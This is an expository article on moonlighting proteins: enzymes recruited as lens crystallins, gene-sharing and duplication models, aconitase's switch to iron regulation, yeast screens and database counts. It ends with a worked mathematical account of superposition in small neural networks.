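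Duck lenses contain plenty of both delta-1 and delta-2 crystallin. The chains join into clusters of four in every combination. Researchers separated the five possible mixtures, from all delta-1 to all delta-2, in *Characterization and enzyme activity of argininosuccinate lyase/delta-crystallin of the embryonic duck lens*. Enzyme activity rose linearly with the share of delta-2, so each delta-2 chain contributed about the same amount whatever its neighbours were.

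That result bears on Wistow's suggestion that, in the elephant shrew, inactive chains would reduce the activity of the active chains in their clusters. Duck delta-1 does not have this effect on duck delta-2. But when chicken delta-1 was present in cultured mouse cells, the activity of the mouse's own enzyme fell, presumably because the two formed mixed clusters. So the effect seems to depend on which proteins are combined.

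Biochemists traced delta-1's loss of activity by building hybrids of the two duck proteins, delta-1 and delta-2. Each chain folds into three regions, called domains, and the five hybrids combined domains from the two proteins in different ways. Only the first domain from delta-2 proved crucial for restoring activity to delta-1, although differences in the second domain may affect how the protein binds its starting material.

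The first domain includes position 89, where active versions of the enzyme have the amino acid histidine and delta-1 has glutamine. This one change reduces the human enzyme's activity by more than 90%. The results from the hybrids are consistent with that but don't show that position 89 is responsible, because each hybrid exchanged a whole domain. A pigeon sequence also had histidine there, even though pigeon lenses have very little enzyme activity, but Wistow suspects that the sequence came from a scarce form of the protein.

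High enzyme activity in the lens does ducks no harm, and Wistow explains its loss in a lens protein as a by-product. Position 89 is on the surface, near the active site but not part of it, and glutamine there may help the protein interact with other structures in the lens. Selection has probably preserved this glutamine, because it has survived gene conversion, in which the cell overwrites part of one copy of a gene with the sequence of a neighbouring copy. Gene conversion has happened often enough that delta-1 and delta-2 within one species resemble each other more than either resembles its counterpart in the other species.

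Wistow also proposed that glutamine might make the protein more stable, but the evidence is mixed. The researchers who made the hybrids found that unfolding takes about 57 kilocalories per mole for delta-1, 63 for delta-2 and 71 for the human enzyme, so delta-1, the most specialised lens protein, was the least stable. They speculated that a looser structure might interact better with water and other proteins.

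The alpha-crystallins specialised less completely. According to Wistow's 2012 review, the human alpha-A and alpha-B proteins are 54% identical and come from an ancient gene duplication. Alpha-B has kept both jobs. It is abundant in the lens and still protects stressed cells in many tissues, notably muscle. Alpha-A has become mainly a lens protein, though small amounts occur elsewhere, particularly in the retina.

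### Lens proteins that stopped being enzymes

The S-crystallins of squid and octopus lenses descend from glutathione S-transferase, an enzyme that helps the body dispose of toxic compounds by attaching a small molecule, glutathione, to them. The gene duplicated many times, and one squid species has about 24 different S-crystallins. Octopuses still have the working enzyme in their digestive glands, so their lens proteins could lose their activity without depriving the animal of the reaction.

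In *Structure of a Highly Active Cephalopod S-crystallin Mutant* (2016), Tan, Cheng and colleagues tried to reverse the change. They used the protein's structure to choose four positions near the active site, where they restored the amino acids found in the enzyme. They also gave the enzyme the four lens amino acids and an extra loop of chain that most S-crystallins have. The table gives their measurements with CDNB, a standard test compound to which the enzyme attaches glutathione. The melting temperature is the temperature at which half of the protein has unfolded.

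| Protein | Top speed, *k*cat (per second) | *K*m for CDNB (mM) | *K*m for glutathione (mM) | Melting point without and with glutathione (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus glutathione S-transferase | 174 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 54.8 and 56.5 |
| Octopus S-crystallin | 0.24 | 3.9 | 0.03 | 48.2 and 55.2 |
| S-crystallin with four positions restored | 5.6 | 0.18 | 6.5 | 39.2 and 39.9 |
| Enzyme altered to resemble S-crystallin | 1.45 | Too high to measure | 3.7 | 42.4 and 41.7 |

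The natural lens protein works at about one seven-hundredth of the enzyme's top speed. Restoring the four positions made it 23 times faster, but still about 30 times slower than the enzyme. The recovery was larger in *k*cat/*K*m, which describes how well an enzyme works when its starting material is scarce. For CDNB, this rose about 500-fold, to within a factor of 12 of the enzyme's value.

S-crystallin also appears to bind glutathione far more tightly than the enzyme does, and glutathione, which is plentiful in lenses at 2 to 10 mM, raises its melting point by 7 °C. Tan and colleagues argue that a lens protein needs to hold on to glutathione, whereas a working enzyme would attach it to another molecule and release it. This is a clear mechanism for adaptive conflict, and it fits the restored protein, which became a faster enzyme, melted 9 °C lower and gained almost no stability from glutathione.

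The other rows of the table complicate the trade-off. The ordinary enzyme is more stable than S-crystallin without glutathione and about as stable with it, so becoming a lens protein did not make the molecule more heat-resistant overall. The altered enzyme lost more than 99% of its speed but gained no protection from glutathione, so that protection must have required other changes. Today's enzyme is also only a relative of the ancestor. Tan and colleagues propose that two of the four positions changed early, the other two changed later and the loop arrived last. They infer this order from which changes all living S-crystallins share.

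Scallops have only one crystallin, omega-crystallin, which descends from the enzyme aldehyde dehydrogenase. Piatigorsky (2008), in *Evolution of Mollusc Lens Crystallins*, reports that it has no enzyme activity and does not bind the enzyme's cofactor, NAD⁺ or NADH. It therefore cannot filter ultraviolet light by binding NADH, as Wistow proposed for birds. Omega-crystallin seems to have a single gene, but that gene belongs to a large family. *Evolutionary origins of Pax6 control of crystallin genes* (2017) traces the family to an ancestral aldehyde dehydrogenase gene that duplicated repeatedly, so related genes could have kept the enzyme's original function.

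### Which came first, the copy or the new job?

Biologists long held that a new protein function had to begin with a gene duplication, a model that the geneticist Susumu Ohno set out in 1970. In this model, the spare copy has no function at first and mutates at random until it gains a useful one. The weakness of the model is that the copy may not last long enough, because mutations that silence, disable or delete it are much more likely than mutations that give it a useful new function.

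In Wistow's recruitment model, a protein gains its second job before its gene is duplicated, and selection then maintains both jobs in the single gene. If the jobs conflict, a chance duplication becomes valuable because each copy can adapt to one job. No gene ever has to survive without being useful. But selection does not cause the duplication, so the jobs may conflict for a long time before a copy appears.

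The lens provides good evidence for several of these steps. In ducks, the genes for lactate dehydrogenase and enolase each do two jobs, so a new job does not require a new gene. Delta-1 is a duplicate that specialised and lost the old activity. But these observations come from different proteins in different animals, and no one has observed a single gene go through the whole sequence.

The order of events is best supported for delta-crystallin. Ducks, geese and swans have high enzyme activity in the lens, and so does the ostrich, a distant relative. This suggests that early birds used both copies in the lens and that chickens and many others later stopped using delta-2 there. The tuatara, a reptile from a very old lineage, may show the stage before the gene duplicated. Wistow's group examined fragments of tuatara delta-crystallin, and all of them seemed to come from one protein, which resembled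 delta-2 and the human enzyme more than delta-1. Protein fragments cannot rule out a second, little-used gene, however, and Wistow noted that DNA analysis was still needed.

It is unclear whether duplication or recruitment came first in the elephant shrew, which has two genes for aldehyde dehydrogenase 1. One encodes the main form in the lens, iris and retina, and the other encodes a form that is more abundant in the liver. The duplication may have followed recruitment, as in Wistow's model, or it may have come first, with the lens then recruiting a copy that already worked mainly in the eye.

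Two specialised copies can also evolve without any conflict between the jobs. After duplication, either copy can lose one job without harm as long as the other still does it, so chance mutations would tend to divide the work even if the jobs had always been compatible. To show adaptive conflict, researchers need evidence that a change that helps one job harms the other. The octopus experiments provide some evidence of this, and the duck's lactate dehydrogenase provides half of what is needed. For delta-crystallin, the glutamine at position 89 is a good candidate for such a change, but its effect in the lens is unknown.

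The earliest stages are also easy to miss. Wistow's example is the stomach lysozymes of cattle, which are versions of an antibacterial enzyme that work in stomach acid. A single lysozyme might once have worked both in the stomach and elsewhere in the body, but the two environments are so different that the conflict would have been severe and the stage when one gene did both jobs would have been short. Later changes would have erased the evidence. Lens enzymes are unusual because so many are still at that stage.

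### Mutations in a shared gene

A single mutation in a gene with two jobs can cause disease in two organs. CRYAB, the human gene for alpha-B-crystallin, is the clearest example among the lens genes because both the lens and muscle depend on its protein. Wistow's 2012 review lists four CRYAB mutations that cause both cataract and myofibrillar myopathy, a disease in which the internal structure of muscle fibres breaks down. Three of them shorten the protein. The fourth, R120G, replaces the arginine at position 120, on the protein's surface, with glycine.

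Other mutations in the same gene have appeared only with cataract. One of these deletes base 450 of the coding sequence, the last of the three bases that specify amino acid 150. It is immediately next to Q151X, a mutation that affects both organs and ends the protein at position 151. Losing one base instead shifts the reading of every base after it, so the cell adds different amino acids. The part of the protein that muscle needs may survive one change better than the other. Muscle disease in the affected people may also have been mild or not yet apparent, and reports on a few families are not enough to tell.

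Alpha-A-crystallin has largely specialised for the lens, and muscle contains little of it. Mutations at its position 116, which corresponds to position 120 in alpha-B, also replace an arginine and cause cataract, but Wistow lists no muscle disease with them. Damage at the same point in the two proteins therefore has different consequences, depending on which tissues rely on each protein.

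## Moonlighting proteins outside the lens and how they switch jobs

Lens enzymes were the first clear case of one protein with two unrelated jobs. Biologists have since reported hundreds of others in organisms from bacteria to humans, and the biochemist Constance Jeffery named them moonlighting proteins in 1999. An enzyme does its job in the lens simply by being present in large amounts. Most other moonlighting proteins do something chemically new in their second job, such as binding RNA or triggering a response in another cell. Conditions around the protein usually determine which job it does.

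### What counts as moonlighting

Jeffery defines a moonlighting protein as a single chain of amino acids that performs two or more distinct functions, each of which matters to the organism. This definition excludes several more common ways for one gene to have several effects. *Multiple Forms of Multifunctional Proteins in Health and Disease* (2020) lists gene fusions, splice variants and fragments of a longer chain as examples.

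A gene fusion joins two separate genes, so the cell makes their proteins as one. Bertolini, Babbi and colleagues (2024), in *MultifacetedProtDB*, describe a human enzyme that is probably an example. It catalyses three reactions on compounds of the vitamin folate. Two happen in one part of the protein chain and the third seems to happen in another, and some bacteria make a separate protein for the third. Splice variants arise because a cell can join the coding pieces of a gene in different ways. The human gene CDKN2A yields two proteins with entirely different sequences, so the gene has two jobs but each protein has one. A gene can also have several jobs because its protein is cut into fragments. The pituitary gland cuts one long protein into pieces that include a hormone for the adrenal glands and a natural painkiller.

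*Moonlighting Proteins at the Candidal Cell Surface* also doesn't count promiscuous enzymes, which accept several starting materials, as moonlighting proteins. Alcohol dehydrogenase in the liver acts on both methanol and ethanol, but in the same pocket and by the same reaction. Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, isn't enough either. People born without a working phenylalanine hydroxylase can have both brain damage and pale hair if untreated, but both result from the loss of one reaction.

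Not everyone keeps to these limits. According to *Multiple Forms of Multifunctional Proteins*, many authors now use "moonlighting" for any protein with unrelated roles, whatever its evolutionary history. Authors disagree on whether Piatigorsky's "gene sharing" is a synonym. *Moonlighting enzymes* (2023) distinguishes promiscuity from moonlighting but treats them as the two main ways a protein can lack strict specificity. Bertolini and colleagues group promiscuous, multidomain and moonlighting proteins under a new label, "multifaceted".

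Individual proteins can also be hard to classify. Some heat-loving microbes carry out two successive steps of sugar synthesis with one enzyme, whose single active site changes shape between the steps. Sharing an active site suggests promiscuity, but the two reactions are so different that most organisms use two unrelated enzymes for them, and biologists generally count the enzyme as moonlighting. ACE2, the protein that the virus behind the 2020 pandemic uses to enter human cells, is harder to classify. It qualifies as moonlighting because it is an enzyme that also helps another protein reach the cell surface. Its use by the virus does not count, since that is not one of its functions. However, the part of ACE2 that helps the other protein closely resembles a separate human protein, so a strict reader could call ACE2 a gene fusion.

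Researchers often call one job "canonical" and the other "moonlighting". Cedano, Huerta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Moonlighting Proteins* that the canonical job is the one discovered first. It is often also the job that evolved first, but delta-crystallin is an exception, because biologists first knew it as a lens protein and its lens job evolved later.

### What makes a protein change jobs

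Some proteins switch jobs just by moving to a different part of the cell. Cytochrome c normally carries electrons inside mitochondria, the compartments where a cell releases most of its energy. If the mitochondria are damaged, it leaks into the surrounding fluid and joins other proteins in a complex that activates caspases, enzymes that dismantle the cell. Cedano and colleagues point out that the cell needs no separate sensor for the damage, because the leaked protein is the signal.

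Phosphoglucose isomerase carries out the second step in breaking down sugar inside cells. In 1986 researchers reported neuroleukin, a protein that cells release and that keeps certain nerve cells alive in culture. Two years later other groups noticed that it had the same sequence as phosphoglucose isomerase. Tumour cells also release the protein, which makes them move more. The enzyme has no known signal directing it out of the cell, so how it gets out is still unclear.

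A protein can do different jobs in different cell types because it meets different partners there. Neuropilin sits on the surface of both nerve cells and the cells that line blood vessels. On a growing nerve fibre it binds a signal that steers the fibre, and on a blood vessel it binds a growth factor that makes the vessel sprout. The duck's lactate dehydrogenase also does different jobs in the heart and the lens.

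Many enzymes work as clusters of chains, called oligomers, and a change in the cluster can expose or hide a binding surface. GAPDH, another enzyme in the breakdown of sugar, works as a cluster of four. Under stress it separates into single chains, which enter the nucleus and affect how the cell copies genes or moves RNA. Peroxiredoxins destroy peroxides with a reactive cysteine, but too much peroxide oxidises the cysteine so far that the enzyme stops working. The disabled molecules then assemble into large complexes that keep other proteins from clumping, much as the alpha-crystallins do.

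A protein can also switch jobs through a more drastic change, by refolding. RfaH, a protein in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, helps the machinery that copies DNA into RNA to keep going. When one end of RfaH comes loose, that end refolds from a pair of helices into a barrel of flat strands, with no change in its amino acids, and then helps to start protein synthesis.

The amount of a substrate or cofactor can also determine which job a protein does. The bacterial enzyme PutA breaks down the amino acid proline. When proline is scarce, PutA binds DNA and keeps its own gene switched off. When proline is plentiful, breaking it down alters a cofactor in PutA, and the protein moves to the cell membrane and works as an enzyme. Human thymidylate synthase, which makes a building block of DNA, binds its own RNA when it has no substrate attached, and this blocks production of more of the enzyme.

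These mechanisms overlap. Hexokinase-1, an example from Bertolini and colleagues, adds phosphate to glucose while attached to the outside of a mitochondrion. When it binds a sugar from bacterial cell walls, it detaches and takes part in the immune response, so its binding and location change together. *Moonlighting Proteins in the Fuzzy Logic of Cellular Metabolism* (Liu and Jeffery, 2020) describes how some copies of a protein can do one job while others in the same cell do the other, and some copies may do both. Some switches are reversible and others are permanent.

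### Aconitase and the control of iron

Aconitase is the best example of a switch that biochemists understand in detail. Human cells have one aconitase in their mitochondria and another, from a different gene, in the cytosol. Both convert citrate to isocitrate, but the cytosolic one also regulates iron. In that role biologists call it iron regulatory protein 1 (IRP1).

The enzyme's active site contains a cluster of four iron and four sulphur atoms. Cysteines in the protein hold three of the irons. The fourth is free to bind citrate while the enzyme removes a water molecule and puts it back in a different position, producing isocitrate.

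When a cell is short of iron, the cluster falls apart, or the cell never builds one into newly made protein. Losing only the fourth iron stops the enzyme from working but does not turn it into a regulator. When the whole cluster is gone, two of the protein's four domains can swing away from the rest, opening a cleft. The cleft fits a hairpin of about 30 bases, called an iron-responsive element, found in certain RNAs. Part of the surface that binds the RNA is the old active site, so a molecule cannot do both jobs at once.

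The effect on the cell depends on where the hairpin lies in the RNA:

- The RNA for ferritin, a protein that stores iron, has one hairpin near its start. IRP1 sits there and prevents the cell from translating the RNA, so the cell makes less ferritin and locks away less iron.
- The RNA for the transferrin receptor, which brings iron into the cell, has five hairpins after the coding part. IRP1 protects this RNA from enzymes that would cut it up, so the cell makes more receptors and takes in more iron.

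When iron returns, the cell rebuilds the cluster. The protein releases both RNAs and becomes an enzyme again. Ferritin rises and the number of receptors falls.

Researchers tested the mechanism by replacing the cysteines that hold the cluster with serine, a similar amino acid that cannot hold it. The altered protein had no aconitase activity and bound the hairpins whether or not iron was present. This shows that regulation does not depend on the chemical reaction, and that the protein responds to the cell's iron supply through the cluster.

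It was less obvious how much the second job matters in a living animal. Mice without IRP1 have nearly normal iron levels on an ordinary diet, because a related protein, IRP2, binds the same hairpins. Mice that lack both die as embryos. The cluster is fairly stable at the low oxygen levels found in most tissues, so most IRP1 there is in the enzyme form. Later experiments did find a distinct role for IRP1, since mice without it make too many red blood cells.

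IRP2 looks much like the kind of specialised copy that can end an adaptive conflict. It has no aconitase activity, and the cell regulates it by destroying it when iron is plentiful. IRP1 has kept both jobs, perhaps because they suit each other so well. Converting citrate and binding RNA are chemically unrelated, but both jobs depend on a part of the protein that is sensitive to iron. "Unrelated", in the definition of moonlighting, therefore has to describe the functions themselves, not the reason it is useful for one protein to have both. *Moonlighting Proteins: Diverse Functions Found in Fungi* (2023) makes a similar distinction between pairs of functions that let a cell sense and respond to a change and pairs where the cell may simply have made use of a protein it already had.

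### Proving a second job

Researchers often suspect a second function when a protein turns up in an unexpected place, or in larger amounts than its known reaction could need. Neither observation proves a second function, and binding in a test tube shows only that two molecules can stick together. Deleting the gene doesn't settle the question either, because it removes all of the protein's functions at once. If the organism then has several defects, the protein may have had several functions, or just one that many other processes depended on.

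The strongest evidence is therefore a mutant protein that has lost one activity and kept the other. *Multiple Forms of Multifunctional Proteins* gives the example of Ure2, a yeast protein that stops the cell from using poor sources of nitrogen when better ones are available. Ure2 is also an enzyme, and researchers have found mutants that no longer control nitrogen use but still work as enzymes.

Even if a mutant loses one job and keeps the other, both jobs may depend on the same activity. If one job needs 80% of a protein's normal activity and another needs only 5%, a mutation that leaves 20% will abolish the first and spare the second. Two mutants with opposite effects rule this out, because reducing a single shared activity cannot produce both. Replacing the cysteines of aconitase's iron-sulfur cluster also avoids this problem, because the mutant loses the enzymatic reaction but binds RNA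 permanently.

Enzymes on the outside of cells have caused the most doubt. Alpha-enolase, which is also the turtle's lens protein tau-crystallin, appears on the surface of many bacteria and some human cells. There it binds plasminogen, a blood protein that the body converts into the clot-dissolving enzyme plasmin. Bacteria that capture plasminogen could use the plasmin to break through tissue.

But enolase is among the most abundant proteins in a cell, and it lacks the usual signals for export or attachment to the surface. Some cells in any culture burst, and the enolase they release could stick to living cells. Plasminogen also binds readily to exposed lysines, which are common on proteins. According to the review of fungi, a plasminogen-binding site can need only a few amino acid changes in a surface loop or at the end of the chain, so one could evolve easily or arise by accident. Harmless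 gut bacteria also have enolase on their surfaces, so finding it on a dangerous species does not show that its presence there evolved to help cause disease.

The best case comes from the pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia. Researchers changed a short stretch of the bacterium's enolase that binds plasminogen, and the altered bacteria bound less plasminogen and were less virulent in mice. Deleting the gene would not have worked, because the bacterium needs enolase to live. This is good evidence for that species, but many of the other reported surface enzymes have no comparable mutant.

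### Eleven yeast enzymes with their chemistry switched off

Biologists found most moonlighting proteins by accident, which makes it hard to tell how common they are. Espinosa-Cantú, Ascencio and colleagues (2017), in *Protein Moonlighting Revealed by Non-Catalytic Phenotypes of Yeast Enzymes*, looked for them systematically. They compared yeast that lacked an enzyme with yeast that had an inactive version of it, intact except for one amino acid that the reaction needs. If the enzyme affects growth only through its reaction, the two should grow equally badly.

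They started from 86 genes that yeast needs to make amino acids. Of these, 56 were available on plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry a gene into a cell, and 18 of the 56 encoded enzymes with one listed function and a well-understood mechanism. They dropped three because none of the mutations destroyed the enzyme's activity, and four more because yeast with the normal gene on a plasmid grew more slowly than ordinary yeast. They tested the remaining eleven in 19 conditions, including acid, alcohol, caffeine, salt and drugs that damage DNA.

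This gave 379 comparisons. In 38.6% of them, deleting the gene made little or no difference. In the remaining 233, the deletion slowed growth. In 70% of those, yeast with the dead enzyme grew no better than yeast without the enzyme. In the other 30%, about 70 cases, yeast with the dead enzyme grew significantly faster, so something about the protein other than its reaction was helping the cell.

Espinosa-Cantú and colleagues also calculated how much of each defect came from the missing reaction. If *G*(dead) and *G*(none) are the growth rates with the dead enzyme and with none, as fractions of the normal rate, the contribution of the reaction is

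*C* = (1 − *G*(dead)) / (1 − *G*(none))

Suppose yeast without the enzyme grows at 60% of the normal rate and yeast with the dead enzyme at 90%. Then *C* = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the lost reaction explains a quarter of the defect. Among the cases where the dead enzyme helped, *C* was below 0.5 in most and zero in a fifth. Intermediate values could mean that a mutation damaged both jobs, or that the jobs affect each other inside the cell.

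Four of the eleven enzymes, Alt1, Bat2, Ilv1 and Ilv2, accounted for most of these cases. To learn more about Ilv1, which helps make isoleucine, the researchers deleted its gene together with each of 3,878 other genes, then repeated the experiment with the dead enzyme in place of the Ilv1 deletion. If deleting two genes together harms yeast more than expected, that suggests the genes work on related tasks. Ilv1 had 345 harmful pairings, and the dead enzyme significantly reduced the harm in 187 of them. Many of the genes in those 187 pairings control how the cell packs its DNA and which genes it uses. This suggests that Ilv1 has a role in regulation, but the experiment didn't identify what it does there.

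The mutations seem sound. Where the researchers had two different inactive versions of the same enzyme, both affected growth in almost exactly the same way. The study appeared in *Genetics* in 2018, and Saccharomyces Genome Database's *Moonlighting Proteins Do Double Duty* (2018) gives the same counts for that version. But an inactive enzyme can still hold a complex of other proteins together, and some biologists might regard that as part of its ordinary job. The experiment could also miss second jobs that don't affect growth, or that matter only in conditions other than the 19 tested. A strong need for the reaction can hide another role too. Bat2's non-catalytic effects disappeared when the researchers also deleted Bat1, a related enzyme that had been compensating for the lost reaction.

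Espinosa-Cantú and colleagues therefore say that the other enzymes should count as having one function "until proven otherwise". One of them, Asn1, forms long filaments, which looked like a possible second job. *Saccharomyces cerevisiae ASN1 and ASN2 are asparagine synthetase paralogs that have diverged* (2019) compared two strains with inactive Asn1, one in which the enzyme still forms filaments and one in which it does not. Both grew as well as normal yeast in rich medium, so the filaments had no separate effect on growth, at least in those conditions.

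Four in eleven is 36%, but eleven is a very small sample. It also wasn't a random one, since all the enzymes make amino acids and had to pass the same filters. Even for a random sample of eleven yeast enzymes, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 69%.

### How many there are

MoonProt, the database that Jeffery's laboratory maintains, had just over 200 entries in its first release in 2014 and 370 in 2018. Database Commons, a catalogue of biological databases, lists more than 500 entries for version 3.0 and gives 2021 as the year of the last update. Most of this growth comes from searches of the literature, so it is weak evidence of how many moonlighting proteins exist.

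The number of human entries depends heavily on who is counting. The figures below come from Bertolini and colleagues, except the prediction, which is reported in Database Commons.

| Collection | Basis for inclusion | Human proteins |
|---|---|---|
| MoonDB, curated part | Published evidence | 47 |
| MoonProt | Published evidence | 103 |
| MultitaskProtDB-II | Published evidence | 185 |
| These three combined | Published evidence | 241 |
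| MoonDB, predicted part | Computer analysis of which proteins interact | 430 |
| MultifacetedProtDB | Published evidence, plus enzymes with several listed reactions | 1,103 |

The three curated databases list 241 proteins between them. Only 15 appear in all three, and the totals imply that another 64 appear in exactly two and 162, about two thirds, in only one. The databases would overlap far more if they were close to complete. The 241 proteins are a little over 1% of the roughly 20,000 that human genes encode, but that share is better treated as a minimum, and only a rough one because some of the entries may be wrong.

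The much larger total in MultifacetedProtDB comes mainly from its wider definition. Of its 1,103 proteins, 532 are enzymes whose listed reactions all belong to the same broad chemical class, and Jeffery would call many of these promiscuous rather than moonlighting. Another 136 catalyse reactions of different classes. Only 144 of its enzymes have a single listed reaction and another function, as aconitase and the lens enzymes do.

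All of these lists favour heavily studied proteins. Cedano and colleagues report that 78% of the human proteins in MultitaskProtDB-II are involved in disease and 48% are targets of current drugs, whereas drugs act on well under a tenth of human proteins overall. Having two jobs may make a protein more likely to matter in disease. But researchers also run more experiments on drug targets, and each experiment is another chance to find a second job. The computer predictions have the same weakness, because proteins studied for decades have more known partners. About a quarter of all entries in MultitaskProtDB-II concern the virulence of microbes, where surface enzymes, and doubts about them, are most common.

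MoonLitDB, which was online in 2026, uses language models to extract functions from published papers. For each function, it lists a confidence score, the supporting sentences and, where possible, the condition that triggers the switch. This makes the evidence much easier to check, as the site tells users to do. But text mining can find only published functions, so it is unlikely to correct the bias towards familiar proteins. Automatic methods could also spread mistakes from older tables. For example, a table in *Genome-scale identification and characterization of moonlighting proteins* (2014) lists iron regulation as the second job of the mitochondrial aconitase, apparently through confusion with IRP1.

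The same bias affects attempts to explain how proteins acquire second jobs. Cedano and colleagues found that 13 of 186 human moonlighting proteins (7%) can switch between two folds, against 0.26% of other proteins, and concluded that refolding is an important source of new functions. Three of the 13, including RfaH, are actually bacterial, though 10 of 186 would still be about twenty times the background rate. A larger problem is that biologists recognise a fold switch only after someone has solved the protein's structure in both shapes, which is rarely done for obscure proteins.

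## How a neural network packs several features into the same neurons

Researchers can record how every neuron in a network responds to as many inputs as they like, so neurons with unrelated responses are much easier to find than proteins with unrelated jobs. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that this neuron responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs.

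To check whether the neuron was detecting something that cats and cars share, the researchers used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shape common to them all. Other neurons in the same network had one clear meaning, such as a curve at a particular angle or a dog's head seen from any side. In 2020, Olah and colleagues conjectured that the mixed neurons appear because a network spreads each feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons.

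### A network small enough to analyse

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the conjecture on very small networks. Each network had to squeeze a list of feature values into a shorter list of numbers and then recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

The input *x* is a list of *n* feature values. Each column of the matrix *W* is one feature's arrow in the smaller space. The network multiplies each arrow by its feature's value and adds the results to get *h*, a list of only *m* numbers. To read a feature back, it measures how far *h* extends along that feature's arrow, as with the furry arrow earlier, and adds a bias *b*. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero.

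The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance *I*:

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues made the inputs sparse, meaning each feature is zero most of the time. Real features seem to be sparse too, since most parts of most photographs contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

### Two features in one number

The smallest case has two equally important features, cat and car, and a single number *h* to hold them both. Each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, and an active feature takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. If *W* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0, the cat's arrow points to the right and the car's points to the left, so

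*h* = *x*(cat) − *x*(car)

*x′*(cat) = ReLU(*h*)

*x′*(car) = ReLU(−*h*)

If the cat feature is 0.8 and the car feature is 0, then *h* = 0.8. The cat reading is 0.8 and the car reading is ReLU(−0.8) = 0, both correct. A car without a cat works the same way with the sign of *h* reversed, and if both features are 0, *h* and both readings are 0. The network makes a mistake only if both features are active. If the cat feature is 0.8 and the car feature is 0.3, *h* is 0.5, so the readings are 0.5 and 0. Each is too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two feature values, and the loss is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18.

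For any input with both features active, the loss is therefore 2*m*², where *m* is the smaller value. The probability that both values exceed *m* is (1 − *m*)², so *m* has the probability density 2(1 − *m*), and the average of *m*² is

∫₀¹ *m*² × 2(1 − *m*) d*m* = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

An input with both features active then costs 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 on average. Such inputs occur with probability *p*², which gives

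*L*(sharing) = *p*²/3

The alternative is to keep only the cat. With *W* = (1, 0) and a bias of *p*/2 on the car's output, the network reads the cat perfectly and always guesses the car's average value, *p*/2. The expected squared error of that guess is the average of the car's squared value, *p*/3, minus the square of its average:

*L*(cat only) = *p*/3 − *p*²/4

At *p* = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.0308 without it, about nine times as high. The table shows where the error comes from.

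| Active features | Probability at *p* = 0.1 | Average loss with sharing | Average loss with cat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Cat alone | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Car alone | 0.09 | 0 | 0.2858 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.3333 | 0.2858 |
| All inputs | 1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |

Sharing does worse than dropping the car only when both features are active, which happens on one input in a hundred. As *p* rises, this happens more often. Sharing has the lower loss as long as

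*p*²/3 < *p*/3 − *p*²/4

Dividing by *p* and collecting terms gives 7*p*/12 < 1/3, or *p* < 4/7, which is about 0.57. If the car matters less than the cat, the threshold is lower. If the cat has importance 1 and the car has importance *I*, where *I* is at most 1, the same steps give *p* < 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*). A car with a tenth of the cat's importance is worth storing only if *p* is below 0.16.

These thresholds come from comparing two settings of the weights, but training can also reach settings in between. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. As sparsity and importance varied, the trained networks also switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, sharing a dimension and giving the feature a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a phase change,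 such as water freezing.

### Why the negative numbers matter

Sharing pays only because ReLU removes negative readings. In a version of the network without ReLU, the loss behaves like

*L* ~ Σ *I*ᵢ (1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ (*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

where *W*ᵢ is the arrow for feature *i* and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of features that the network represents poorly or not at all, and the second is the cost of interference. For the arrows 1 and −1, the first sum is 0 and the second is (−1)² + (−1)² = 2. Dropping the car costs 1 in the first sum and nothing in the second. Without ReLU, then, sharing costs twice as much as dropping a feature, however rare the features are. With ReLU, the interference from one active feature becomes ReLU(−1)² = 0.

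Similar arrangements appear with more features. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions in which to store five features of differing importance. With dense inputs, it stored only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, like the cat and the car. At 90%, it stored all five, with their arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

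In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, so an active feature with a value of 1 adds about 0.31 to each neighbour's reading. ReLU alone cannot remove this positive interference, but longer arrows and a negative bias can cancel it. If the squared length of each arrow is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the active feature's reading is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and each neighbour's is 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45 ≈ 0. The same adjustment makes the network underestimate weak features, so a feature with a value of 0.5 gets a reading of only about 0.28.

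When features tend to occur together, overlap between their arrows can help the network read them correctly. Suppose two features always appear together with the same value *x*, and both have an arrow of length 0.71 pointing in the same direction. Then *h* is 1.41*x*, and each reading is 0.71 × 1.41*x* = *x*, which is correct even though half of it comes from the other feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference, in contrast to the usual picture of interference as noise to filter out. In its experiments, ReLU networks arranged related features in clusters when the networks had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. A network can therefore place two features close together because they occur together in the data, as well as because it has too few dimensions to keep them apart.

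### How many features can be active at once

In a space with many dimensions there is far more room for arrows that are almost at right angles. If *n* arrows share *d* dimensions and the overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

√((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1)))

With 1,000 neurons, this lower limit is 0.030 for 10,000 features and only 0.032 for a million. The number of features active together therefore limits the network more than the number stored, because the small overlaps between active features add up.

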